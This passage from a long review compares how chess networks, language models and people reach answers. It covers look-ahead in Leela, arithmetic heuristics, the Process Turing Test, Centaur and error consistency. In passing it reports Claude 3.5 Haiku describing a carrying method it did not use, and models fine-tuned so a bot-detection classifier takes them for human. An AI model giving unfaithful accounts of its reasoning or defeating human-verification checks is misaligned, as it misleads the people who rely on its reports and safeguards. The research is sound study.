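where p is the move's probability. A drop of 1.88, for example, takes a move from 50 per cent to 13.

The logit lens, which Hu and colleagues applied to language models, can also show which move a chess network ranks highest at each layer. Researchers pass that layer's activations directly to the final stage, which converts them into move probabilities. This produces a ranking of moves without requiring researchers to decide in advance which concepts to look for. But the final stage was trained on the last layer's activations, so rankings from earlier layers may not accurately reflect what those layers encode.

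### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In 2021, McGrath and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero, which had learned entirely from games against itself and so could not have picked up human concepts by imitating people. They took positions from 100,000 games in a chess database and scored each position on various concepts. Some of these, such as king safety and mobility, came from Stockfish 8, an older engine that scores them using rules its programmers wrote. The researchers defined another 116 themselves, including forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins. They probed each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps.

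Probes could read many of the concepts from AlphaZero's network. From training step 64,000 onwards, a probe at the tenth layer accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts began to be readable at around step 32,000, when the network's opening moves were also changing rapidly. Early in training, material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. King safety and mobility became important only later.

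The opponent's checkmate threats became easier to read from one layer to the next. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. Some other concepts, including the overall score for threats, were easiest to read in an early layer and then became harder to read, perhaps because the network had already used them. A few, mostly about pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

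In the 12 positions where a probe's estimate of White's chances most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before applying the rules. AlphaZero's network has to account for these captures itself. A concept that both systems share may therefore cover different things in each, depending on what the rest of the system does.

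AlphaZero shows that a network can learn human concepts without human games. This is limited evidence of a humanlike process, because chess itself could lead people and networks to the same concepts. Any strong player must register that a queen is under attack, whatever its method. The probes could also detect only concepts that someone had defined beforehand, so they would have missed any that AlphaZero had but people lacked. A newer technique partly avoids this problem by first splitting activations into recurring features, which people then label. Monroe and colleagues used it on Maia-3, and many of the features matched motifs such as forks and pins.

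McGrath and colleagues cautioned that a probe can succeed even when the network represents something that merely coincides with the human concept. They suggested changing the activations to test whether the network uses the concept, but warned that this could push the network into states that never occur naturally.

### Look-ahead inside a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made changes of this kind in Leela. They studied only its policy network, a 15-layer transformer rated above 2600 on Lichess without search. Like Maia-3, it treats each of the 64 squares as a unit, so researchers can test the squares one by one.

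The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. Because easy puzzles might not need look-ahead, they kept only the roughly 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White wins by putting a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's turns separately. If the network had only learned what good knight moves look like, the activations on h4 should matter no more than those on most other squares.

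Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. Jenner and colleagues left out the first move's square and the altered square, which matter for obvious reasons. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

They also found an attention head that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Of the head's 4,096 attention weights in any position, one links these two squares. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did more harm than zeroing all the others together. Other heads follow the way a particular type of piece moves, such as the knight. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square lowered the log odds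 by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves in such puzzles, because interfering with information about those moves changed its choices. The results don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect of its own, which Jenner and colleagues could not fully explain.

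*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. A probe could still detect the seventh move, but only weakly. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from these later moves, but only when the destination squares followed certain patterns. This head mattered most when checkmate was near, and a different head was more active in other positions.

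Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disrupting the activations on the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely, so the choice depended on both lines. But Cruz concedes that the experiments can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

People look ahead too, but probably not in this way. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the computations behind competing moves in a newer Leela network ran largely in parallel. Players who think aloud describe one line after another, though they would have to do so even if they considered several at once. A more certain difference is that a person can return to a line and calculate further, while Leela's policy network passes every position, easy or hard, through the same 15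 layers.

The word "depth" can make the network's resemblance to human players look closer than it is. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the skill rating that Maia-3 takes as an input from 700 to 2500 without changing the network. For each move of interest, Litman removed the eight-layer network's 128 attention heads one at a time and calculated the average layer of the heads that mattered. For knight forks, that average was 0.88 layers deeper at 2500 than at 700.

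Litman notes that the shift to deeper layers resembles how human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But using a deeper layer is not the same as looking more moves ahead. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, and it also occurred for quiet moves and blunders.

### When the network drops the solution

Look-ahead found inside a network may not determine the move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Leela rescales its activations after every step, which would distort the usual logit lens, so they switched off the later layers' contributions but kept the rescaling.

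A tournament between the layers tested whether the intermediate move choices were meaningful. Playing strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 993 at layer 5, reached only 1082 by layer 10, then climbed to 2268 at the output. The type of move chosen also changed across layers. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the top choice went from queen moves to captures, then to checks and a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning knight sacrifice.

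In other puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer and then dropped from first place. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. Those filters also gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so such failures are fairly common among hard puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also required that, after the correct first move, the network give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50 per cent. This excluded puzzles where a middle layer happened to pick the right first move but the network could not continue.

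The lost moves had much in common. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. Most of the correct first moves were checks or captures, but the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of cases. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning, which shares its layers with the output that chooses moves. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

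### Testing the cause of the override

To check whether a failure of look-ahead explained the lost solutions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single attention weight again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. However, probes of an untrained network also did worse on the puzzles with lost solutions.

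So look-ahead was still working, though its effects were somewhat smaller. It may not have produced every intermediate solution. The researchers took puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single attention weight displaced the move from first place in only 29.9 per cent of them. Other routes may have carried the same information, or simpler patterns may have supported the move.

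Most of the change came very late. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the correct move still led after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, remained to displace it. To find out what the late layers favoured, Sandmann and colleagues again used the scoring rules of Stockfish 8. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, they calculated how much each layer's choice of moves would change it on average:

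Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is −25. If a later layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average is zero, so the later layer favours king safety more. Leela's early and middle layers tended to favour moves that threatened the opponent and exposed the opposing king. Its late layers gave more weight to moves that protected Leela's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

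That pattern is only a correlation, so the researchers tried to reverse it by steering. Using ordinary positions rather than puzzles, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, just before the override. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

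The result supports the view that a preference for safety displaced the solutions, but steering did more than restore them. With steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Based on the published percentages, these make up roughly 240 of the 519 gains. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so any push towards aggressive play has an advantage on them. The logit lens shows directly that the network drops the correct move, but the evidence for why is less specific.

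The network might also have been doing what its training rewarded. During training, Leela's full engine searches each position, and the policy network's probabilities are adjusted towards the share of search visits each move received. If the search had also favoured the quiet moves, the network's preference for them would not have been a failure. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. By the measure used in training, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search result than the final output was in 77.5 per cent of the puzzles.

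Such positions probably never came up in training. The network's preference for safety is a heuristic, and the network applied it even where it didn't hold. When the full engine had enough time to search, it recovered the lost solutions, but the final layer slowed this down. On puzzles the network already solved, the final layer made the search more efficient.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested their causes in only one, and they do not explain exactly how the network implements the preference. Lin and colleagues describe a single position that fits the same account. White could give checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to computations that gave too much weight to defence.

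### How this differs from Einstellung

Leela's error resembles the Einstellung effect in chess experts, because both Leela and the experts play a move that looks sound instead of the best one. Someone who saw only the moves might explain both errors the same way.

The order of events seems to be reversed. The experts found the familiar solution first, kept looking at it and apparently never reached the better one, whereas Leela reaches the better move in its middle layers and switches to the safe move at the end. A particular checkmate that they recognised kept the experts from the better solution, while a preference that applies to many kinds of position seems to move Leela away from it. A closer human parallel to Leela would be a player who finds a sacrifice, works out that it wins, and then plays safe because the sacrifice looks too risky.

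The evidence about human players is much more limited, because eye movements and spoken thoughts record far less of the process than a list of every activation does. The experiments showed that the familiar mate caused the failure, but not at what stage. Players may never have considered the better solution, or they may have noticed it briefly and dropped it without being able to report it. Their eye movements support the first explanation, but people can take in squares they aren't looking at. Researchers can't apply a logit lens to a chess player or replace part of the player's thinking with thinking from another position.

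Still, the difference matters for correcting the error. A player stuck on one idea needs to look at another part of the board, whereas Leela has already computed the right move and needs a weaker preference for safety or a search that overrules that preference. The phenomenon may also occur outside chess. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which middle layers contain the right answer but later layers override it, for instance after the model has been given false examples.

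### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some systems may lack a general algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such an algorithm in four language models, using short problems such as 226 − 68. They patched individual neurons, the units within a layer, to find which ones affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of its performance.

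Each of these neurons tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more likely. Suppose a second neuron does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for those between 140 and 165. Then 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely, although none of them subtracts anything. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

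They then removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on problems to which that type applied, and fell less on other problems. When the model gave a wrong answer, it still had applicable neurons, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

The method differs from the column-by-column addition that children learn, but the choice of models may have contributed to the difference. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it never receives the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models reading one digit at a time might work differently. They also point out that they sorted the neurons into categories chosen by people.

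Later studies have not settled the matter. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a definite algorithm in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation, like moving a hand around a clock dial. On a dial with ten positions, moving 8 steps on from 6 leads to 4, the last digit of 14. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 4 could correspond to one position on such a dial.

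Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the exact last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Its explanation was more humanlike than its computation, probably because it had learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote.

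The heuristics account has gained some support. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same sums as equations, word problems and computer code, and found a core set of neurons that the models used for all three forms. When a model solved a sum in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The rules are therefore less tied to the wording of a problem than one might expect. But these models also process each number as a single symbol, and the researchers sorted the neurons using Nikankin and colleagues' categories. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified account.

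Carrying is a natural test because the school method of addition requires it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used a probe to read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. But changing the carries in the activations rarely changed the sum in the right way. In the most successful test, Dalton took pairs of problems and swapped the part of their activations that seemed to encode a carry. The model gave the predicted answer in 8 of 64 cases, while simple patching produced it in none of another 64. The model may not use the carries that the probe detects, or it may store them in a form that these interventions can't isolate.

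Results on very long sums also suggest that models lack a reliable procedure. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that current language models add unreliably without tools, especially beyond 50 digits, although larger models do better. A person with pencil and paper would repeat the same step for every column. But people also make mistakes in long sums, so a rising error rate alone does not show that a model uses a different method. It would be more informative to look at the kinds of error, such as whether a wrong digit tends to follow a missed carry.

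## Comparing behaviour when people and AI score equally

Tracing a carry through a network requires access to its activations, and companies keep the networks behind most of their strongest models private. Researchers can still give people and AI systems the same task, record what each does at every step, and see whether the steps differ even when the scores match. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 short tasks and calls the approach a Process Turing Test. A machine succeeds in Alan Turing's 1950 test if its answers pass for a person's, and judges in a recent version took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. In a Process Turing Test, the way the machine reaches its answers must also pass for a person's.

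### Equal scores on 13 of 30 tasks

Most of the tasks came from cognitive psychology and tested memory, perception, decisions or planning. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Each task took less than a minute and had at most ten trials. Rmus and colleagues analysed results from 97 people they had recruited online and from 150 runs by AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did the whole set 50 times.

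Each task had one score, such as accuracy or points won, and several process measures. The scores of people and agents did not differ significantly on 13 of the 30 tasks. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the scores were equal, but the gaps were also small as measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For example, if people average 70 points and agents average 74, both with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.4. The median d was 0.08 on these 13 tasks and 1.29 on the other 17.

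For each task, the researchers then trained a classifier to tell people from agents. They rated it by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it judges a randomly chosen person more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a classifier gives three people scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for seeming human, and gives two agents 0.6 and 0.2. The person scores higher in five of the six person-agent pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

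| Information given to the classifier | Mean AUC, 13 matched tasks | Mean AUC, 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Process measures | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The 0.55 is low partly because the researchers chose these 13 tasks for their similar scores. Over all 30 tasks, scores alone reached 0.77 and process measures about 0.87. The classifier also had several process measures but only one score. Some of those measures are the score split into parts, such as accuracy on Stroop words that match their ink colour and on words that don't. These show a pattern of errors but don't record any steps.

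Fifty runs of one model are also not like fifty different people. The classifier was trained and tested on different runs of the same three agents, so it may have learned to recognise those particular models. Leaving one agent out of training and then testing on it would show whether the differences apply to AI agents more generally. All three models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

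### Switching after a loss

The Iowa Gambling Task shows what such process measures can add. The player draws ten cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Decks C and D are less risky than A and B, but the player has to discover this. Two of the measures are win-stay, the share of wins after which the player draws from the same deck, and lose-shift, the share of losses after which the player switches decks.

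Two players can finish with the same balance even if only one player's choices closely follow the results. Suppose each wins on five of their first nine draws and loses on four. The first stays after every win and changes after every loss, so win-stay and lose-shift are both 1. The second stays after three of the wins and two of the losses, so win-stay is 0.6 and lose-shift is 0.5. Both have the same stickiness, which measures how often a player repeats their previous choice, because each does so five times out of nine.

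With four losses, lose-shift can take only five values, so it is an imprecise measure of a single player, though averages over many players are more reliable. Other measures include how evenly a player spreads draws across the decks, and how much more often the player chooses decks C and D in the second half than in the first.

Averaged over the measures for this task, Gemini differed from people by a d of 0.56, GPT-5 by 1.91 and Claude by 3.32. But Claude was the closest to people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task (d = 0.48), in which players work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. GPT-5 was the closest on a task in which players turn over tiles to gather information (d = 0.27). So a general ranking of how humanlike the agents are would be misleading.

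### Differences that come from the setup

People saw the tasks in a browser and used a mouse and keyboard. The agents received a screenshot on each trial and returned a line of structured text, such as a pair of coordinates, which a program turned into a click or key press. This difference affects several of the measures. In a picture puzzle like those websites use to block bots, people and agents did equally well but clicked the tiles in different orders. A person's order depends partly on where their hand and eyes already are, whereas an agent has no hand or eyes. Timing measures, such as how long a player takes to aim a slingshot, may partly reflect the software that relays the agent's actions. Rmus and colleagues attribute many of the agents' low scores on tasks with moving images to the fact that the agents saw only snapshots.

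People and agents also received different instructions. In the tile task, the player turns over numbered tiles to judge which of two rows has the higher average. People were told that each tile they turned over carried a points penalty and that they should keep the penalty low. The agents' prompt didn't include this penalty, so it was sensible for an agent to turn over more tiles than people did. In a test of visual memory, people saw coloured squares flash up and disappear, while the agents' prompt included both the picture of the squares and the question. The agents had nothing to hold in memory, just as a network doesn't have to remember a chess position that stays in its input.

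These problems do not explain every difference. Two of the agents behaved very differently from people when choosing a deck of cards, which needs no fine control of a mouse. But an AUC of 0.88 measures how well a classifier can separate people in one setup from agents in another, and it is unknown how much of that separation is due to the setup. Researchers could estimate this by having some people work from still screenshots, follow the agents' instructions and type their answers as coordinates.

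Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells a service for checking that a website's users are people. The same three had already written an essay for Roundtable, where they were developing that service. The essay, *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, argued that people and language models think in fundamentally different ways and that scaling will widen the gap. So they had a commercial interest in finding a difference and already believed one existed. However, they also tested how easily a model could be trained to hide the difference, which was less in Proof of Human's interest.

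### A model trained on ten million choices

One way to make a model behave more like people is to train it on their choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, had done this on a large scale with a model called Centaur. Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, the fourth author of the Process Turing Test paper, also worked on it. The team wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, trial by trial, to make a dataset called Psych-101, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, by training it further on this dataset to predict each choice from the text before it. This left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

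The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured error by the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Centaur's average was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 per cent, while the others gave it 56 or 57 per cent. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third slot machine to a two-machine gambling task, or moved to logical reasoning, which Psych-101 does not cover.

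Binz and colleagues concluded that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language" and presented such a model as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. They also reported that its internal activations predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did. Their institute's press release made a bolder claim in its title, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

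### Training on the measures themselves

Rmus and colleagues compared Centaur with the three agents on the card-deck, card-sorting and tile tasks, which are easy to write out as text. Centaur's average difference from people across the process measures was d = 0.44, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude.

Part of that gap may arise because developers train language models to be assistants that give correct and helpful answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), models predicted people's choices less well after this training than before it. The average effects were small (d = 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the type of training), but they were larger in newer generations of one model family.

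Rmus and colleagues then trained five open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. One version learned to predict each action that people took in a given task. The other also received a penalty whenever its process measures differed from the human averages:

total loss = action loss + λ Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here fₖ is the model's value for measure k, μₖ and σₖ are the human mean and standard deviation, wₖ is the measure's weight, and λ scales the whole penalty. Suppose people change decks after 60 per cent of losses on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Before weighting, a model that changes decks after 80 per cent of losses has a penalty of 1 on this measure, and one that does so after 70 per cent has a penalty of 0.25.

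The table gives each distance from people as a mean d. The percentages are the shares of sessions that a classifier mistook for human. The two right-hand columns are averages over the five model sizes.

| Test | Centaur | Trained on actions | Trained on process measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, main measures | 0.44 (44%) | 0.40 (42%) | 0.22 (66%) |
| Same task, measures left out of training | 0.40 (43%) | 0.38 (34%) | 0.36 (39%) |
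| A different task | – | 0.62 (17%) | 0.66 (20%) |

Two random groups of 50 people from the same population would differ by a d of about 0.16 on average, so 0.22 is not far above what chance alone would produce. But the advantage of training on process measures nearly vanished on measures left out of the training, and it disappeared on other tasks. The left-out measures are also not a fully independent check, because measures of the same task can be linked by arithmetic. For instance, stickiness can be calculated from the win-stay and lose-shift rates and the numbers of wins and losses.

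The two methods of comparison can also give conflicting results. Among the models trained on process measures, the largest was the furthest from people, at 0.40, yet the classifier labelled 90.5 per cent of its sessions as human. The smallest was the closest, at 0.06, but the classifier labelled 74 per cent of its sessions as human.

If a system has been trained to match people on a measure, a match on that measure is much weaker evidence of a humanlike process. Suppose that 80 per cent of systems with a humanlike way of choosing would change decks after losses about as often as people do, and that 10 per cent of other systems would do so by coincidence. A match then multiplies the odds that a system is humanlike by eight. If developers train every system until it matches, nearly all systems of both kinds will match, and the odds hardly change. The penalty in the formula falls whenever the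 model's average moves towards the human one, whatever happens inside the model. The chess model Allie learned to predict thinking time from clock records, so its predictions have the same weakness.

The results on a different task are more informative because the training did not target them. If a model had acquired a general human way of learning from wins and losses, some of its resemblance to people should have carried over. A little may have, since the distances of 0.62 and 0.66 were still smaller than those of the three agents. But the classifier recognised at least four-fifths of these sessions as artificial.

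### Is Centaur a theory of cognition?

Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well and that Psych-101 is useful. They dispute what this contributes to a theory of the mind, as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues do in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story from the journal *Science*, Bowers's team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers compared Centaur and people to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently. The digit test matters because the limit on human memory is one of the first things a theory of memory has to explain.

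*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) notes, as Oh and Gobet do, that Centaur specifies no mechanism. It adds that a theory of cognition must rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one. The paper also points out that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur receives. The original participants often saw pictures and had to respond at a set pace, so Centaur's task differs from theirs, much as the agents' tasks differed from those in the browser.

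Another worry is that Centaur may predict choices without using the task instructions. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order always to answer J. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than before but still better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand instructions. The result with the false order is ambiguous, though, because Centaur's developers claim that it can both predict people's choices and simulate participants. A simulated participant should have obeyed the order, but a good predictor should have ignored it, since the transcript still showed a person who was plainly not answering J every time.

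Oh and Gobet ran a more detailed check on their own smaller models, which they had trained on the same data. They hid what participants had seen and the feedback participants had received, but left past choices visible. The models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance, which counts against the idea that such models only continue a pattern of key presses. But some shortcuts may remain. *HumanDec* (2026), a study of models trained on people's judgements of images, found that one model kept part of its advantage after the researchers removed the images.

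### The LAPITHS test

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike output. They applied their framework, LAPITHS, to the two-step task, one of the experiments that the Centaur paper relied on most. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a rocket makes its rare trip to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while one who uses a model of the task will take the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet. People mix the two strategies, and Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mixture.

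Da Pelo and colleagues nevertheless scored Centaur at only 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility. It got 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.37 for generality, but 0.17 for structure, which counts for half the total. For structure, they asked whether Centaur meets four requirements from theories of human learning. It keeps earlier events available, but has no humanlike memory limit, does not change its parameters after feedback, and has no explicit step that combines the rockets' usual routes with the value of each planet.

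The missing memory limit is a clear difference from people. The last judgement is less certain, because Da Pelo and colleagues inferred from Centaur's design that it lacks the step and did not look for it in the activations. A network can carry out a step that nobody built into it, as Leela does when it looks ahead within a single pass. The total also depends on the weights they chose, and it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when they varied those weights by 30 per cent.

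Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that ordinary language models can fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur. The best one had a negative log-likelihood of about 0.54 on the two-step task, compared with Centaur's 0.51. But these models had access to a file that listed which aliens would give treasure on each trial, which no participant knew in advance. When the researchers removed that information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. The comparison therefore does little to weaken Centaur's result. The researchers also advise caution, partly because they had to estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling.

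Their objection to Centaur's results on response times is stronger. In those results, people took longer over choices about which the model was less certain. But that uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned from people's choices, so it doesn't separately measure how long the model works on a problem. As with reasoning tokens, the same choices may simply be hard for both people and models.

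### How Centaur's authors have responded

Centaur's developers do not seem to have answered these criticisms point by point. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to its questions about Liu and Ding's study before publication. The developers' 2026 paper on post-training contains a partial reply. In a larger collection of experiments, Centaur predicted people better on tasks not in its training data, with an average d of 0.28. This result answers the criticism that training on human choices helps only with familiar experiments, but it does not address the criticism that Centaur specifies no mechanism.

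In the original paper, the researchers had also used Centaur to find faults in an explicit model, as Kuperwajs and colleagues did with their four-in-a-row network. Participants chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics, and the new model fitted the data as well as Centaur.

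## Comparing the errors of people and machines

Centaur's developers improved an explicit rule by studying the choices it predicted wrongly. Errors are also useful for comparing a person with a machine, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If two students both say that 7 × 8 is 56, one may have remembered it and the other may have added up eights. If both say 54, they more likely made the same mistake, such as confusing 7 × 8 with 6 × 9. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the same reasoning when they tested how well Maia predicted both chess players' blunders and their good moves.

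On an easy test, a person and a machine may both score close to 100 per cent, which leaves almost no errors to compare. On a very hard test, shared errors can wrongly suggest a shared method, since almost anyone will misidentify a badly blurred photograph, whatever method they use. Researchers therefore need to know how many errors two systems would share by chance, as well as the human-human baseline.

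### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, the extent to which two systems get the same items right and wrong beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The idea came from David Green, a psychologist who argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict both a person's average response and their response to each stimulus. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between two people who rate the same things.

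Both systems answer the same questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of questions that both systems get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement is what this share would be if the two systems' errors were unrelated. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ it is

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

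A κ of 0 means the two systems share as many errors as chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. A negative κ means they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 68 questions, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree in this way on 76, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Each system misses 20 questions, and they miss eight of the same ones, compared with the four expected by chance.

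Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share of results (successes and failures) that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement. The two systems in the example agree as often as they would if one had copied a quarter of its results from the other and worked independently on the rest.

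κ is harder to interpret when the two systems differ in accuracy. If one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, they must disagree on at least 35 questions in 100. Their expected agreement is 0.59 and their observed agreement can't exceed 0.65, so κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the weaker system misses every question that the stronger one misses. If one system makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is always zero. A machine can therefore look less humanlike on this measure just because it is more accurate.

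Error consistency also doesn't measure whether two systems give the same wrong answer. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a chair, κ counts that as agreement. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, is a kappa calculated only from the answers to questions that both systems got wrong.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. But two people can use the same strategy without making similar errors. If both add long columns of figures by the same school method, they may slip at random places, and their errors will then overlap little more than chance would predict. A low κ between a person and a machine is therefore good evidence of different strategies only if people's errors are consistent with one another on the same questions.

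### Networks that err like one another

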